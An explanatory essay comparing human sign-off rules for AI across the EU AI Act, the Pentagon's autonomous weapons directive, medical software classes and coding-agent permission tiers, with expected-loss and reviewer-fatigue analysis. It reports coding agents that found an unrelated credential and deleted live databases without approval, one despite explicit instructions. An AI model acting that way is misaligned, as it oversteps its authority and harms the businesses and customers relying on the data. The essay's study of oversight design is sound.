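# Who decides which AI decisions need human sign-off

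## What a sign-off rule is, and four ways of writing one

A sign-off rule for artificial intelligence requires a named person to approve an AI system's actions before they happen, or the system itself before it is used. Governments write such rules into product law and military policy, regulators apply them to medical software, and software companies build them into tools that act on a user's computer. An AI system that scores loan applications or edits code makes far more decisions than anyone could review, so whoever writes the rule must draw a boundary between what needs sign-off and what does not. The EU's AI Act, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the classes for medical software and the permission settings of coding agents each draw that boundary differently.

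In April 2026, a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs software commands with little supervision) deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It searched for another, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send the hosting company, Railway, a command to delete a storage volume that held the live data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and no person had approved it.

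Several parties had decided beforehand whether a person must agree, each for a different part of the process. The agent ran inside Cursor, a coding tool, under written rules from Cursor and from PocketOS. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive git commands (git records the history of code) unless the user explicitly requested them, but the deletion was not a git command. On Railway's website, a deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it in the meantime. Through Railway's API, the interface for programs, the same deletion ran at once and could not be undone, as Abdelwahab explained on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. PocketOS had left a credential on disk that gave access to the whole account. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know that it could do more.

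Railway recovered the data and changed the API so that deletions made through it now also wait 48 hours. Crane had called for a different kind of remedy, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself.

### Sign-off and oversight

Crane's remedy is sign-off, which means that a system or an action may not go ahead without a named person's approval. Railway's is a form of oversight, which means that a person can watch, correct or stop a system, but no approval is needed beforehand. If everyone is away for a long weekend, sign-off keeps the database from being deleted until someone approves it, while under Railway's remedy the database is deleted when the 48 hours run out.

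The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, those subject to its strictest duties short of a ban, but this does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each decision. One use on the Act's high-risk list is scoring the creditworthiness of a bank's customers. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires the provider (whoever develops and supplies the system) to build it so that people can monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. *Article 26* of the same text requires the deployer (whoever uses the system in their work, here the bank) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone at the bank to approve a score before it takes effect. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date these duties begin for uses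 on the list.

The Act does require actual sign-off in one area, the use of systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum uses. Some police searches of recorded material for a particular suspect also need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority. This arrangement falls somewhere between the two categories, because the police may file the request up to 48 hours late and start the search without approval, but must stop and delete the data if the request is refused.

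A sign-off rule can also be stated without any mechanism to enforce it. Nolan (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The instructions amounted to a sign-off rule, but the agent was still able to act without approval. Crane drew the same lesson from his own case and argued that credentials and interfaces must enforce the rule, rather than text that a model is supposed to obey.

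### Approving a system and approving an action

A rule can require a system approval, which is given once to a whole system before anyone sells, fields or uses it, or an action approval, which is given to a single decision or action when it is taken. The person who approves a system has time and documents but has to imagine the situations in which it will operate. The person who approves an action can see the actual situation, but is often in a hurry and has often already reviewed many similar ones. Neither kind of approval fully replaces the other, so it matters a good deal which one a rule requires.

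The Pentagon's directive requires anyone who proposes to develop an autonomous weapon system to get it approved through a review by some of the department's most senior officials, unless an exemption applies. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. In 2021, however, Colonel Marc Pelini, who then oversaw requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said publicly that existing policy obliged the military to have a human within the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. A four-star general said something similar two months later. Both were mistaken, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Pelini believed that policy barred him from using autonomy that it allowed and even exempted from the review.

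CSIS was describing the 2012 directive. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, and ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that an official called the new text "a clarification, not a major change". The directive still aims to have commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. That wording allows a commander to judge when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

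With coding agents, the word "approval" no longer implies that a person approved the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in the company's coding agent that hands approvals to a permission checker, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of a person. New sessions on three of the product's subscription plans have started in this mode since 14 August 2026, according to Hightower (2026). The check may be a good one, but an action it allows has not had sign-off, because no person approved it.

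### Five questions for any rule

Rules this different need a common set of questions before anyone can compare them.

1. What does the rule sort: a use, a system or a single action?
2. By what test? It may look at a stated purpose, a technical capability, the harm that could follow, or what a user has asked for.
3. Who applies the test? Often it is the party that would save time or money from a lenient answer.
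4. When? A decision taken before a product goes on sale cannot draw on anything that comes to light later.
5. How can someone correct a wrong answer, and who has the power to do it?

The EU AI Act sorts systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Under *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, with exceptions for minor tasks, or if it is part of certain regulated products that an outside body must assess. Providers classify their own systems, but *Article 80* lets a national authority overrule a provider that wrongly claims an exception.

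The test in the Pentagon's directive is whether a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A working group advises the military departments and agencies on whether a given weapon needs senior approval, as DefenseScoop (2023) reported when the Pentagon was setting up the group. High-level officials can waive the review, for example "in cases of urgent military need", a power that Human Rights Watch (2023) counts among the directive's loopholes.

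Medical regulators sort software products. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators develop common approaches, grades medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and how heavily care relies on the output. Products in a higher class generally get closer scrutiny before sale. Once a product is approved, the recommendations it gives doctors don't need separate approval.

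Coding agents sort individual actions into permission tiers, which determine whether an action is allowed, checked, referred to a person or refused. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project, while most other commands go to the permission checker. Many products ask the user for approval instead. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined had users approve individual operations.

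| | EU AI Act | Pentagon directive | Medical software classes | Coding-agent tiers (Claude Code auto mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What unit?** | A system with a stated use | A weapon system | A software product with a stated use | One action |
| **What test?** | Purpose on the Act's list, or a role in certain regulated products | Ability to select and engage targets without further operator intervention | Severity of the condition and reliance on the output | Likely effect of the action, and whether the user authorized it |
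| **Who sorts?** | The provider, under official supervision | Military departments and agencies, with a working group's advice | The manufacturer, subject to the regulator | The vendor's default rules and the user's settings, then the checker |
| **When?** | Before sale or first use | Before formal development and before fielding | Before sale | Just before the action |
| **What correction?** | An authority reclassifies the system; the Commission amends the list | Advice from the working group; waivers lift the review without changing the class | The regulator reclassifies the product | The user edits the rules; repeated blocks bring in a person |

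The grid doesn't show how human involvement affects a system's classification. In the Pentagon's scheme, it can change the class. A weapon that engages only targets selected by an operator is semi-autonomous, and so falls outside the definition that triggers review and sign-off by senior officials. In the EU, by contrast, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It can help a provider show that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and so qualifies for an exception, but a provider cannot leave the high-risk class simply by requiring that a human be involved.

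### Misses, false blocks and automation bias

Any boundary can produce two kinds of error. Suppose a coding agent proposes ten actions. Six are harmless, and four are mistakes that an attentive user would refuse: deleting a live database, overwriting a colleague's work, sending a customer file to an outside address and switching off the security logs. The boundary holds back the first three mistakes but lets the agent switch off the logs, which is a miss. It also holds back two of the harmless actions, and those are false blocks.

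Among the actions the boundary should stop, the miss rate is the share it lets through, here one in four, or 25%. Among acceptable actions, the false-block rate is the share it stops, here two in six, or 33%. Engineers usually call these the false-negative and false-positive rates, and Anthropic uses those terms when reporting on its permission checker. The terms also apply to whole systems. For example, it is a miss when a provider wrongly treats its credit-scoring product as low-risk.

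A boundary can bring its miss rate to zero by stopping every action, or its false-block rate to zero by stopping none. The share of actions that are mistakes also matters. If the two rates stay the same but the agent proposes 1,000 actions, still with only four mistakes, the boundary stops three mistakes and 332 harmless actions. The person who reviews those 335 requests should refuse fewer than one in a hundred of them.

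That person can also let an error through. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and the EU's Article 14 requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to remain aware of it. Anthropic describes a related problem, approval fatigue, in which users who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the user in the ten-action example sees three real mistakes, refuses two and approves the third, the boundary's own miss rate is still 25%. The miss rate for the boundary and the user together is 50%, because two of the four mistakes have gone ahead, one of them with the user's approval on record.

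## What makes a decision high stakes

A miss rate counts each mistake once, whether the agent deleted a live database or overwrote an afternoon of a colleague's work, but anyone who writes a sign-off rule has to rank the two. Rules usually do this with words such as "high-risk", "critical" or "sensitive", which combine at least seven tests: how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it reaches, who bears it, how much time remains to correct it, and whether someone's rights are at issue. The tests agree on many decisions, where it hardly matters which one the rule's writer had in mind, but they disagree on some.

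### Seven tests and their hard cases

Severity is the size of the harm if the action goes wrong. If severity were the only test, people would have to review almost every action, since nearly any command on a company's live server could, in rare circumstances, bring the server down. Judging by probability alone would flag errors that are likely but trivial. For example, an agent that drafts newsletters will probably make a typing error in most of them, but these errors don't need a manager's sign-off.

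Reversibility is more popular with designers of agents. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) sort actions by two properties, whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if wrong. The second property matters because equally permanent actions can do very different amounts of damage. An agent clearing disk space might run one command that permanently deletes a thousand temporary files nobody will miss and a small audio file that is the only recording of the user's late father. The command doesn't show which files anyone would want back. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale from 0, for a reversible action inside the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm across a whole company. Losing the recording resembles the low end in affecting only one person's files and the high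 end in being permanent.

A reversible action can also be high stakes if it is repeated a million times. If a billing agent overcharges a million customers by one dollar each, a refund can reverse any single charge. But if each customer needs five minutes to notice the error and claim the dollar, refunding everyone takes more than 83,000 hours of customers' time, and many will never claim. A person who approved the charges one at a time would see nothing alarming in any of them. A rule that assesses single actions can therefore miss the stakes entirely, and in this case the whole batch needs approval.

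Measuring stakes by the number of people affected would classify the billing error as high stakes, but it would also rank that error above an insurer's wrongful refusal to cover one patient's transplant.

The time left to correct an error is a separate factor from reversibility, because it depends on somebody noticing the error. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps in the supply chain to reorder too much stock. Someone could correct the figure in seconds at any point, but they have to do it before the order goes out, and a wrong number in a spreadsheet doesn't trigger an alert.

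The stakes also depend on who bears the harm. A lender that wrongly rejects a good applicant loses some interest income, while the applicant may lose a house. If the lender ranks decisions by its own potential losses, wrongful rejections come near the bottom. PocketOS's agent deleted data that car-rental firms relied on for their bookings, and those firms had no part in setting the agent's permissions.

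A rights test ignores the size of the harm. If a city's software wrongly fines a driver $20, the loss is small, refundable and confined to one person, yet many people would say the driver is entitled to have a human consider the case. But almost any operation on personal data involves privacy, even sorting a mailing list, so a rule that required sign-off whenever a right was involved would cover most office work.

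People who agree on the tests can still disagree about where each one starts to matter. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers (one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance) and label 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard. The cautious reviewer marked 45 as safe, and the pragmatic one marked 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Giving the personas different temperaments guaranteed some disagreement, so the figure is little guide to how much human reviewers would differ. It does show that people with different tolerance for risk can judge the same actions very differently. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) met the same problem with *Magentic-UI*, a research prototype of an agent that works alongside its user. They report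 that they had no ground truth for when the agent should interrupt, and they settled its instructions by trying the system out.

### The expected-loss test

Most of these tests fit into one calculation, which compares what happens on average with and without a reviewer. Take an action that is worth *v* if it is acceptable and causes a loss *L* if it is harmful, and let *p* be the chance that it is harmful. Without review, its average value is

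(1 − p)·v − p·L

A reviewer costs *c* per action, catches a share *r* of the harmful ones and wrongly stops a share *f* of the acceptable ones. In the terms used earlier, *f* is the reviewer's false-block rate, and *r* is one minus the reviewer's miss rate. With review, the average value is

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·v − p·(1 − r)·L − c

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves p·r·L − (1 − p)·f·v − c. Review therefore pays when

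**p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·v**

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the reviewer's time plus the good work the reviewer delays.

In an example with invented amounts, one action in 5,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $50,000, a review costs $2, and false blocks are rare enough to ignore. The expected loss without review is $10 per action. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and the company's permission checker stopped 89%. If *r*, the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches, is 13.6%, a review saves $1.36 per action, which is less than its $2 cost. At 89%, it saves $8.90. The review breaks even when *r* is 20%.

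The 89% figure is for software, which costs much less than a person's time and whose approval does not count as human sign-off. The comparison still matters for sign-off because it shows that whether a decision is high stakes depends on the reviewer as well as the action. Review is worth its cost once the possible loss exceeds about $11,200 with the better reviewer, or about $73,500 with the worse one. Two companies using the same agent for the same work could therefore reasonably set different thresholds for requiring sign-off.

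False blocks can also change the result. If the better reviewer also stops one acceptable action in ten, and an acceptable action is worth $100, wrongly stopped work costs about $10 per action. Review then costs $12 and saves $8.90.

Severity and the number of people affected both raise *L*, the loss from a wrong decision. If someone can reverse the action and notices in time, *L* shrinks to the cost of the repair. The calculation leaves out rights entirely. Who bears the harm also affects *L*, though less visibly, because the person doing the calculation decides whose losses to count. A lender that counts only its own losses will correctly calculate that reviewing rejections is a waste of money.

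The calculation also treats each action as independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead lets the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews, since errors build on earlier errors. If the harm didn't grow this way, the lowest-cost policy would be to review everything when the harm per unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review nothing. Because it does grow, the best policy can be to review only some of the actions. In one worked example, reviewing about a fifth of the actions minimizes the total cost even though the harm per action is only a third of the review cost.

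### Each addition to the list weakens the rest

Both calculations hold the quality of review constant regardless of how much people review, which is almost certainly wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

If *r* falls as the queue grows, adding an action to the list also worsens review of the actions already on it, a cost the simple test leaves out. Suppose, again with invented amounts, that a reviewer sees ten risky requests a day, each with an expected loss of $100, and catches 17% of the harm. Review then prevents $170 of expected loss a day and costs $20 in time. Suppose the reviewer then gets sixty routine requests a day as well, each with an expected loss of $1, and the average catch rate falls to 10%. Review now prevents $106 of the $1,060 total expected loss and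 costs $140, so a net gain of $150 a day becomes a net loss of $34. Reviewing the routine requests accounts for $114 of that difference, because it costs $120 and prevents $6 of loss. The other $70 comes from worse review of the original ten requests.

Turan simulated reviewer fatigue on the same 125 coding actions, about two-thirds of which called for approval or refusal. The simulated reviewer makes no errors up to a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With double the capacity, the safest setting sent 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent. Turan assumed the decline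 in reliability, so the simulation cannot show that real people tire at this rate, but it does show how much the results depend on whether they tire. In a separate calculation without fatigue, where a missed catastrophe counted as fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to refer almost everything.

People also respond to long review queues by turning review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the actions had run under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. For those users, *r* is zero for dangerous actions as well as trivial ones.

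Whoever lists the decisions that need sign-off is therefore allocating limited reviewer attention. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who has less capacity for a fragile module after rechecking a reliable one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a control in which an organisation sets a maximum load for each reviewer and risk tier. When requests exceed that load, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The limit at least makes the trade-off visible. Without it, each request gets less attention as requests increase, and the approval record doesn't show the change.

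### Unknown odds and rare disasters

One objection to the expected-loss test is that it gives no guidance on new kinds of action, which are the ones rule-writers most want advice about. The test needs a value for the probability *p*, which people normally estimate from how often similar actions have gone wrong, but a new kind of action has no such history.

That is too strong, because a short record still puts a limit on *p*. If an action has run *n* times without harm, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible chance of harm at about 3/*n*. After 100 harmless runs, it could still be 3%. With a $50,000 loss, even the reviewer who catches 13.6% might be saving $204 per action, far more than the $2 cost. That reviewer stops being worth the money when *p* falls below about 1 in 3,400, and it takes roughly 10,000 harmless runs to be confident of that. A cautious rule would therefore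 start with review and relax it as evidence accumulates, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also advises. But the runs have to be alike. A new model version or a new customer's data can make the old record irrelevant, and an action that nobody foresaw has no record.

Rare disasters are harder to handle because the test uses an average loss, which can depend mostly on events too rare to appear in anyone's data. Suppose that each action in the earlier example also has a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying a company worth $1 billion. That adds $100 to the expected loss per action, ten times as much as all the ordinary accidents together. Review by the weaker reviewer now saves almost $15 and is easily worth its cost, provided that the reviewer is as good at spotting the disaster as at spotting other problems. But a company that had logged a million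 actions would have about a 90% chance of never having seen the disaster that makes this review worthwhile. Using an average also assumes that the company can spread the loss over later actions, which it can't do if it has gone bankrupt.

One response is to stop averaging. In *READY or Not* (2026), an organisation sets the reliability it requires, then looks for the cheapest amount of human review that achieves it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) gives each task separate budgets for money, risk and human attention, and an agent may work alone only if it stays within all three. Either approach prevents a large saving in staff time from outweighing a small chance of ruin. Neither supplies the missing probability. A reliability target can even hide the disaster, because a ruined company and a misfiled invoice each count as one failure unless someone adds a separate limit for the worst outcomes.

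Almost any action could conceivably lead to catastrophe, and requiring sign-off for all of them would exhaust reviewers. For the few actions that could realistically end a company, it is usually better to remove the agent's ability to take them than to rely on a tired reviewer to reject them.

### Decisions that some people reserve for a person

Another objection is that even if the arithmetic is right, it doesn't settle the matter for decisions to kill, to punish or to refuse care.

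1. These decisions deliberately impose a grave harm on a particular person, or withhold something that the person badly needs.
2. Someone in that position is entitled to a decision-maker who considers their case, can give reasons and can answer for the result.
3. Software cannot answer for a result in this sense.
4. An entitlement of this kind does not give way because ignoring it would save money or reduce errors on average.
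5. A person must therefore make the decision, even where review fails the expected-loss test.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. If software wrongly refused treatment half as often as doctors do, someone who cares only about outcomes would let it decide, since requiring a doctor would mean that more patients wrongly go without treatment. Someone who accepts the fourth step would keep the doctor and accept the extra errors, or look for an arrangement that used both. Measuring error rates won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the way a decision is made matters apart from its result.

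Many sign-off rules also fall short of what the argument requires. A doctor who signs refusals in bulk without opening the files has not considered anyone's case, so a signature alone does not meet the second step. The argument applies to fewer decisions than people sometimes claim. It gives no reason to have a person approve a database deletion, however expensive, unless the deletion also wrongs somebody.

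A California law, *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), lets health plan staff approve a doctor's request for treatment, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify it on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances, and a denial sent to the provider must include the responsible professional's name and telephone number. A health plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime.

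Some rules require human sign-off for only one outcome of a decision. A health insurer needs a physician's sign-off to deny a $50 test, but not to approve a $200,000 operation. The EU rule on face recognition similarly requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but requires no confirmation of a non-match.

There are two ways to defend such a rule. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's history or needs, according to the Mountain View Voice. That argument is about accuracy, so it would no longer apply if the software became good enough. He also said that AI should never replace physicians' judgment, which is closer to the argument from entitlement and would still apply however much the software improved. The expected-loss test offers some support as well, once it counts everyone's losses. An insurer loses money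 on a wrongful approval, but it saves the price of the treatment on a wrongful denial while the patient bears the harm, so it has little reason to pay for careful review. Physicians have their own interest in the outcome, and the California Medical Association sponsored the bill, according to the California State Senate page on it.

PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that state legislatures are moving to regulate AI in coverage decisions. Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026* summarises a federal bill that would require a licensed professional to personally decide any denial involving medical judgment, and would forbid that professional to presume that the AI's output is valid. A federal law would matter because state rules have limited reach. Monahan's *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (2026) notes that ERISA, the federal statute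 on employee benefits, overrides much state law and leaves patients with few remedies. It also cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore's framework for agentic AI tries to cover all of these concerns with one list. The government launched it in January 2026 as guidance for organisations, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and issued version 1.5 in May. IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, and suggests four kinds:

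- **High-stakes actions and decisions**, such as editing sensitive data, final decisions in fields like healthcare or law, and actions that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- **Outlier behaviour**, for example an agent that opens a database outside its work, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
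- **User-defined limits**, such as approval for any purchase above an amount that the user chooses.

The list covers more than the level of risk. Final decisions about someone's health or legal position go to a person whatever the expected loss, which leaves room for the argument from entitlement. The checkpoint for outliers is triggered by behaviour that departs from the usual pattern, so it needs no estimate of *p*. User-defined limits let people set their own boundary according to their tolerance for risk, though only for losses that are theirs to accept.

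Irreversibility causes the most trouble in practice. Read literally, a checkpoint for irreversible actions would require a person to approve every email from a customer-service agent, and the framework acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. Organisations therefore have to narrow the checkpoint, and the framework's case study of Dayos, a business-software company, shows one way to do so. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. The last criterion accounts for reviewers' limited attention from the start, though it doesn't measure harm.

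The scores produced three tiers. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. Dayos bars the agent from the most dangerous 10%, which includes security changes and releases to live systems, even with an engineer's approval.

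The lowest tier is based on the assumption that every action in it can be reversed, so that errors do no lasting damage. A password reset is only partly reversible. An engineer can reset the password again, but if the first reset went to an impostor, a second one won't undo the exposure of what was in the account.

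## How the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses

Dayos chose the tiers for its own tickets and can change them whenever it likes. The EU's AI Act gives companies less choice because the law lists the uses that count as high-risk. The Act defines risk much as the expected-loss test does, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a provider doesn't have to estimate either one to classify a product. Legislators have already judged the risk of whole categories of use, and the provider has to work out whether its product belongs to one of them.

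### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route in Article 6 covers products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, the AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body before sale.

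In a lift that needs such an assessment, software that detects a hand between the closing doors is a safety component, but software that predicts where the next passenger will call from, so that the lift can wait there, probably isn't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience or better performance. But it still counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The prediction software would therefore be high-risk if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open.

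A system can be high-risk under Annex I without Article 14, which covers human oversight, applying to it directly. Annex I has two sections, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in the second, such as cars, trains and drones. Lawmakers expect the separate rules for each of those sectors to adopt equivalent requirements eventually. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery into the second section and obliges the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

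The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, with 25 entries in eight areas.

| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; sorting them by sensitive traits; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and critical digital infrastructure |
| Education | Deciding admission; evaluating learning; judging what level of education someone should get; detecting cheating in tests |
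| Employment | Targeting job advertisements; filtering applications; deciding on promotion or dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits; scoring individuals' credit; pricing life and health insurance; ranking emergency calls and patients |
| Law enforcement | Assessing who may offend or become a victim; lie detection; judging evidence; profiling in investigations |
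| Migration and borders | Lie detection; assessing travellers' risk; helping to examine asylum and visa applications; identifying people |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research and apply the law; influencing how people vote |

The list is exhaustive, as the European Commission stresses in its draft guidelines, so a system can operate in a listed area without being classed as high-risk. For example, the list covers pricing health insurance but not car insurance. The entry on credit scores excludes fraud detection, and the entry on identifying people at borders excludes checks of travel documents. The Act as a whole doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of their risk.

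### An admissions tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells universities a tool that reads incoming applications and files them by degree programme. To classify the tool, the company would take these steps.

1. Establish the intended purpose. Marketing counts as well as the manual, so a brochure that promises to "find your best applicants" can change the result even if the manual mentions only filing.
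2. Check Annex I. Admissions software is not a lift, a toy or any other product on that list, so the first route doesn't apply.
3. Check Annex III. The education area includes systems meant to determine admission to institutions at all levels. For a tool sold to employers, the matching entry covers analysing and filtering job applications, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives CV-sorting software as an example.
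4. If the use is on the list, see whether one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) fits.
5. Check whether the system profiles people. If it does, no exception is available.
6. Before sale, either meet the duties for high-risk systems or record why an exception applies.

The filing tool can probably leave the high-risk class at the fourth step. The draft guidelines describe almost the same product, one that sorts school or university applications by the grade or level applied for, and count this as a narrow procedural task if the product doesn't evaluate the applicants.

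The company then adds a score from 0 to 100 for how likely each applicant is to finish the degree. Under the draft, scoring or ranking input counts as a value judgement, so the tool's task is no longer narrowly procedural. The task isn't merely preparatory either, because the score evaluates a particular case. The tool also uses personal data to predict how people will perform, which is profiling, and profiling alone would keep it in the high-risk class. Selling the filing and the scoring as separate modules wouldn't change the classification, because the Commission would assess modules that work together as one system.

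The two versions may differ very little technically. Both process the same documents for the same staff, and even labelling some documents "useful" and others "less useful" would probably disqualify the filing tool from its exception.

### The four exceptions and the rule on profiling

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system is meant for at least one of four kinds of work.

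1. It performs a narrow procedural task. Besides filing, the Commission's examples include converting scanned documents into text, finding duplicates and flagging incomplete forms so that staff can return them.
2. It improves the result of a finished human activity. A tool may polish a decision letter that an admissions officer has already written, but it may not propose a substantially different decision.
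3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. For example, it may point out that a teacher has graded one class unusually harshly. It must not replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review, which on the Commission's reading means that the reviewer considers the original evidence as well as the flag.
4. It performs a preparatory task. A tool may find the admission rules that apply to an application, but it may not recommend what to do with that application.

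A provider that meets one of these conditions doesn't have to show separately that the system is safe. The European Commission considers one condition enough even if some risk remains. The four conditions are exhaustive, so a provider that meets none of them cannot leave the high-risk class, even with excellent evidence that its scoring tool harms nobody.

The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because it sees them as exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the opening words of Article 6(3), which require that the system pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A tool that only "categorises" documents therefore does not qualify for the exception if its categories materially influence the decision.

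Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height need not be profiling if the system draws no conclusion about them. A hiring system can also stay high-risk because it profiles people other than the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern, which might fit the third exception. But the system stays high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

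This rule applies only to systems already on the list, though people sometimes shorten it to "profiling is always high-risk". A film service that profiles its viewers is not high-risk under Annex III, because recommending films is not a listed use.

### Why adding a human doesn't change the class

If the vendor of the scoring tool requires an admissions officer to approve every rejection, the tool is still high-risk on the Commission's reading, because its purpose hasn't changed. Human oversight is also one of the duties the Act imposes on high-risk systems, so a provider can't avoid the other duties by providing oversight.

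Article 6(3) depends on whether the system materially influences the outcome, which the draft judges by what the system gives the officer. General information, such as the text of the admission rules, leaves the whole assessment to the officer. A recommendation or an evaluation of the particular applicant plays what the Commission calls a decisive role. This is the draft's answer if the vendor argues that a score has little influence when an officer reads every file.

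This presumption is sensible, although it won't hold in every office because some officers will ignore the score. The provider classifies the product before anyone has used it, when nobody can check how carefully future customers will review its output. If a promise of human review were enough, providers would readily make it and would have little reason to check whether anyone kept it.

This reading isn't settled law. Article 6(5) gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines, and the Commission published a draft on 19 May. The consultation was due to close on 23 June but ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission appears not to have published an adopted version by early December 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard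 notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

### The provider's file and the public entry

A provider can use an exception without an authority's approval. The provider makes the assessment itself, documents it before the system goes on sale and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the documentation. The draft guidelines suggest that it should describe the system's purpose, explain why the use is on the list, state which exception applies and why, and explain why the system doesn't profile anyone.

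The 2026 amendment kept the duty to register but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarize their grounds for claiming the exception or name the countries where they sell the system. The entry still lists the provider, the product, its purpose and status, and the exception claimed. An applicant who looks up the filing tool would learn that the vendor relies on the exception for narrow procedural tasks, but not why the vendor thinks it applies.

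The European Union justified the change as a way to reduce compliance costs, and described registration itself as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The saving looks small, because the provider must still record its reasons in its own file. The loss to outsiders is larger, because a buyer who checks the database can still see that a vendor claims an exception but has to ask the vendor for the reasoning. The draft guidelines, published before the amendment, encourage organisations that buy AI systems to check the database as part of their due diligence.

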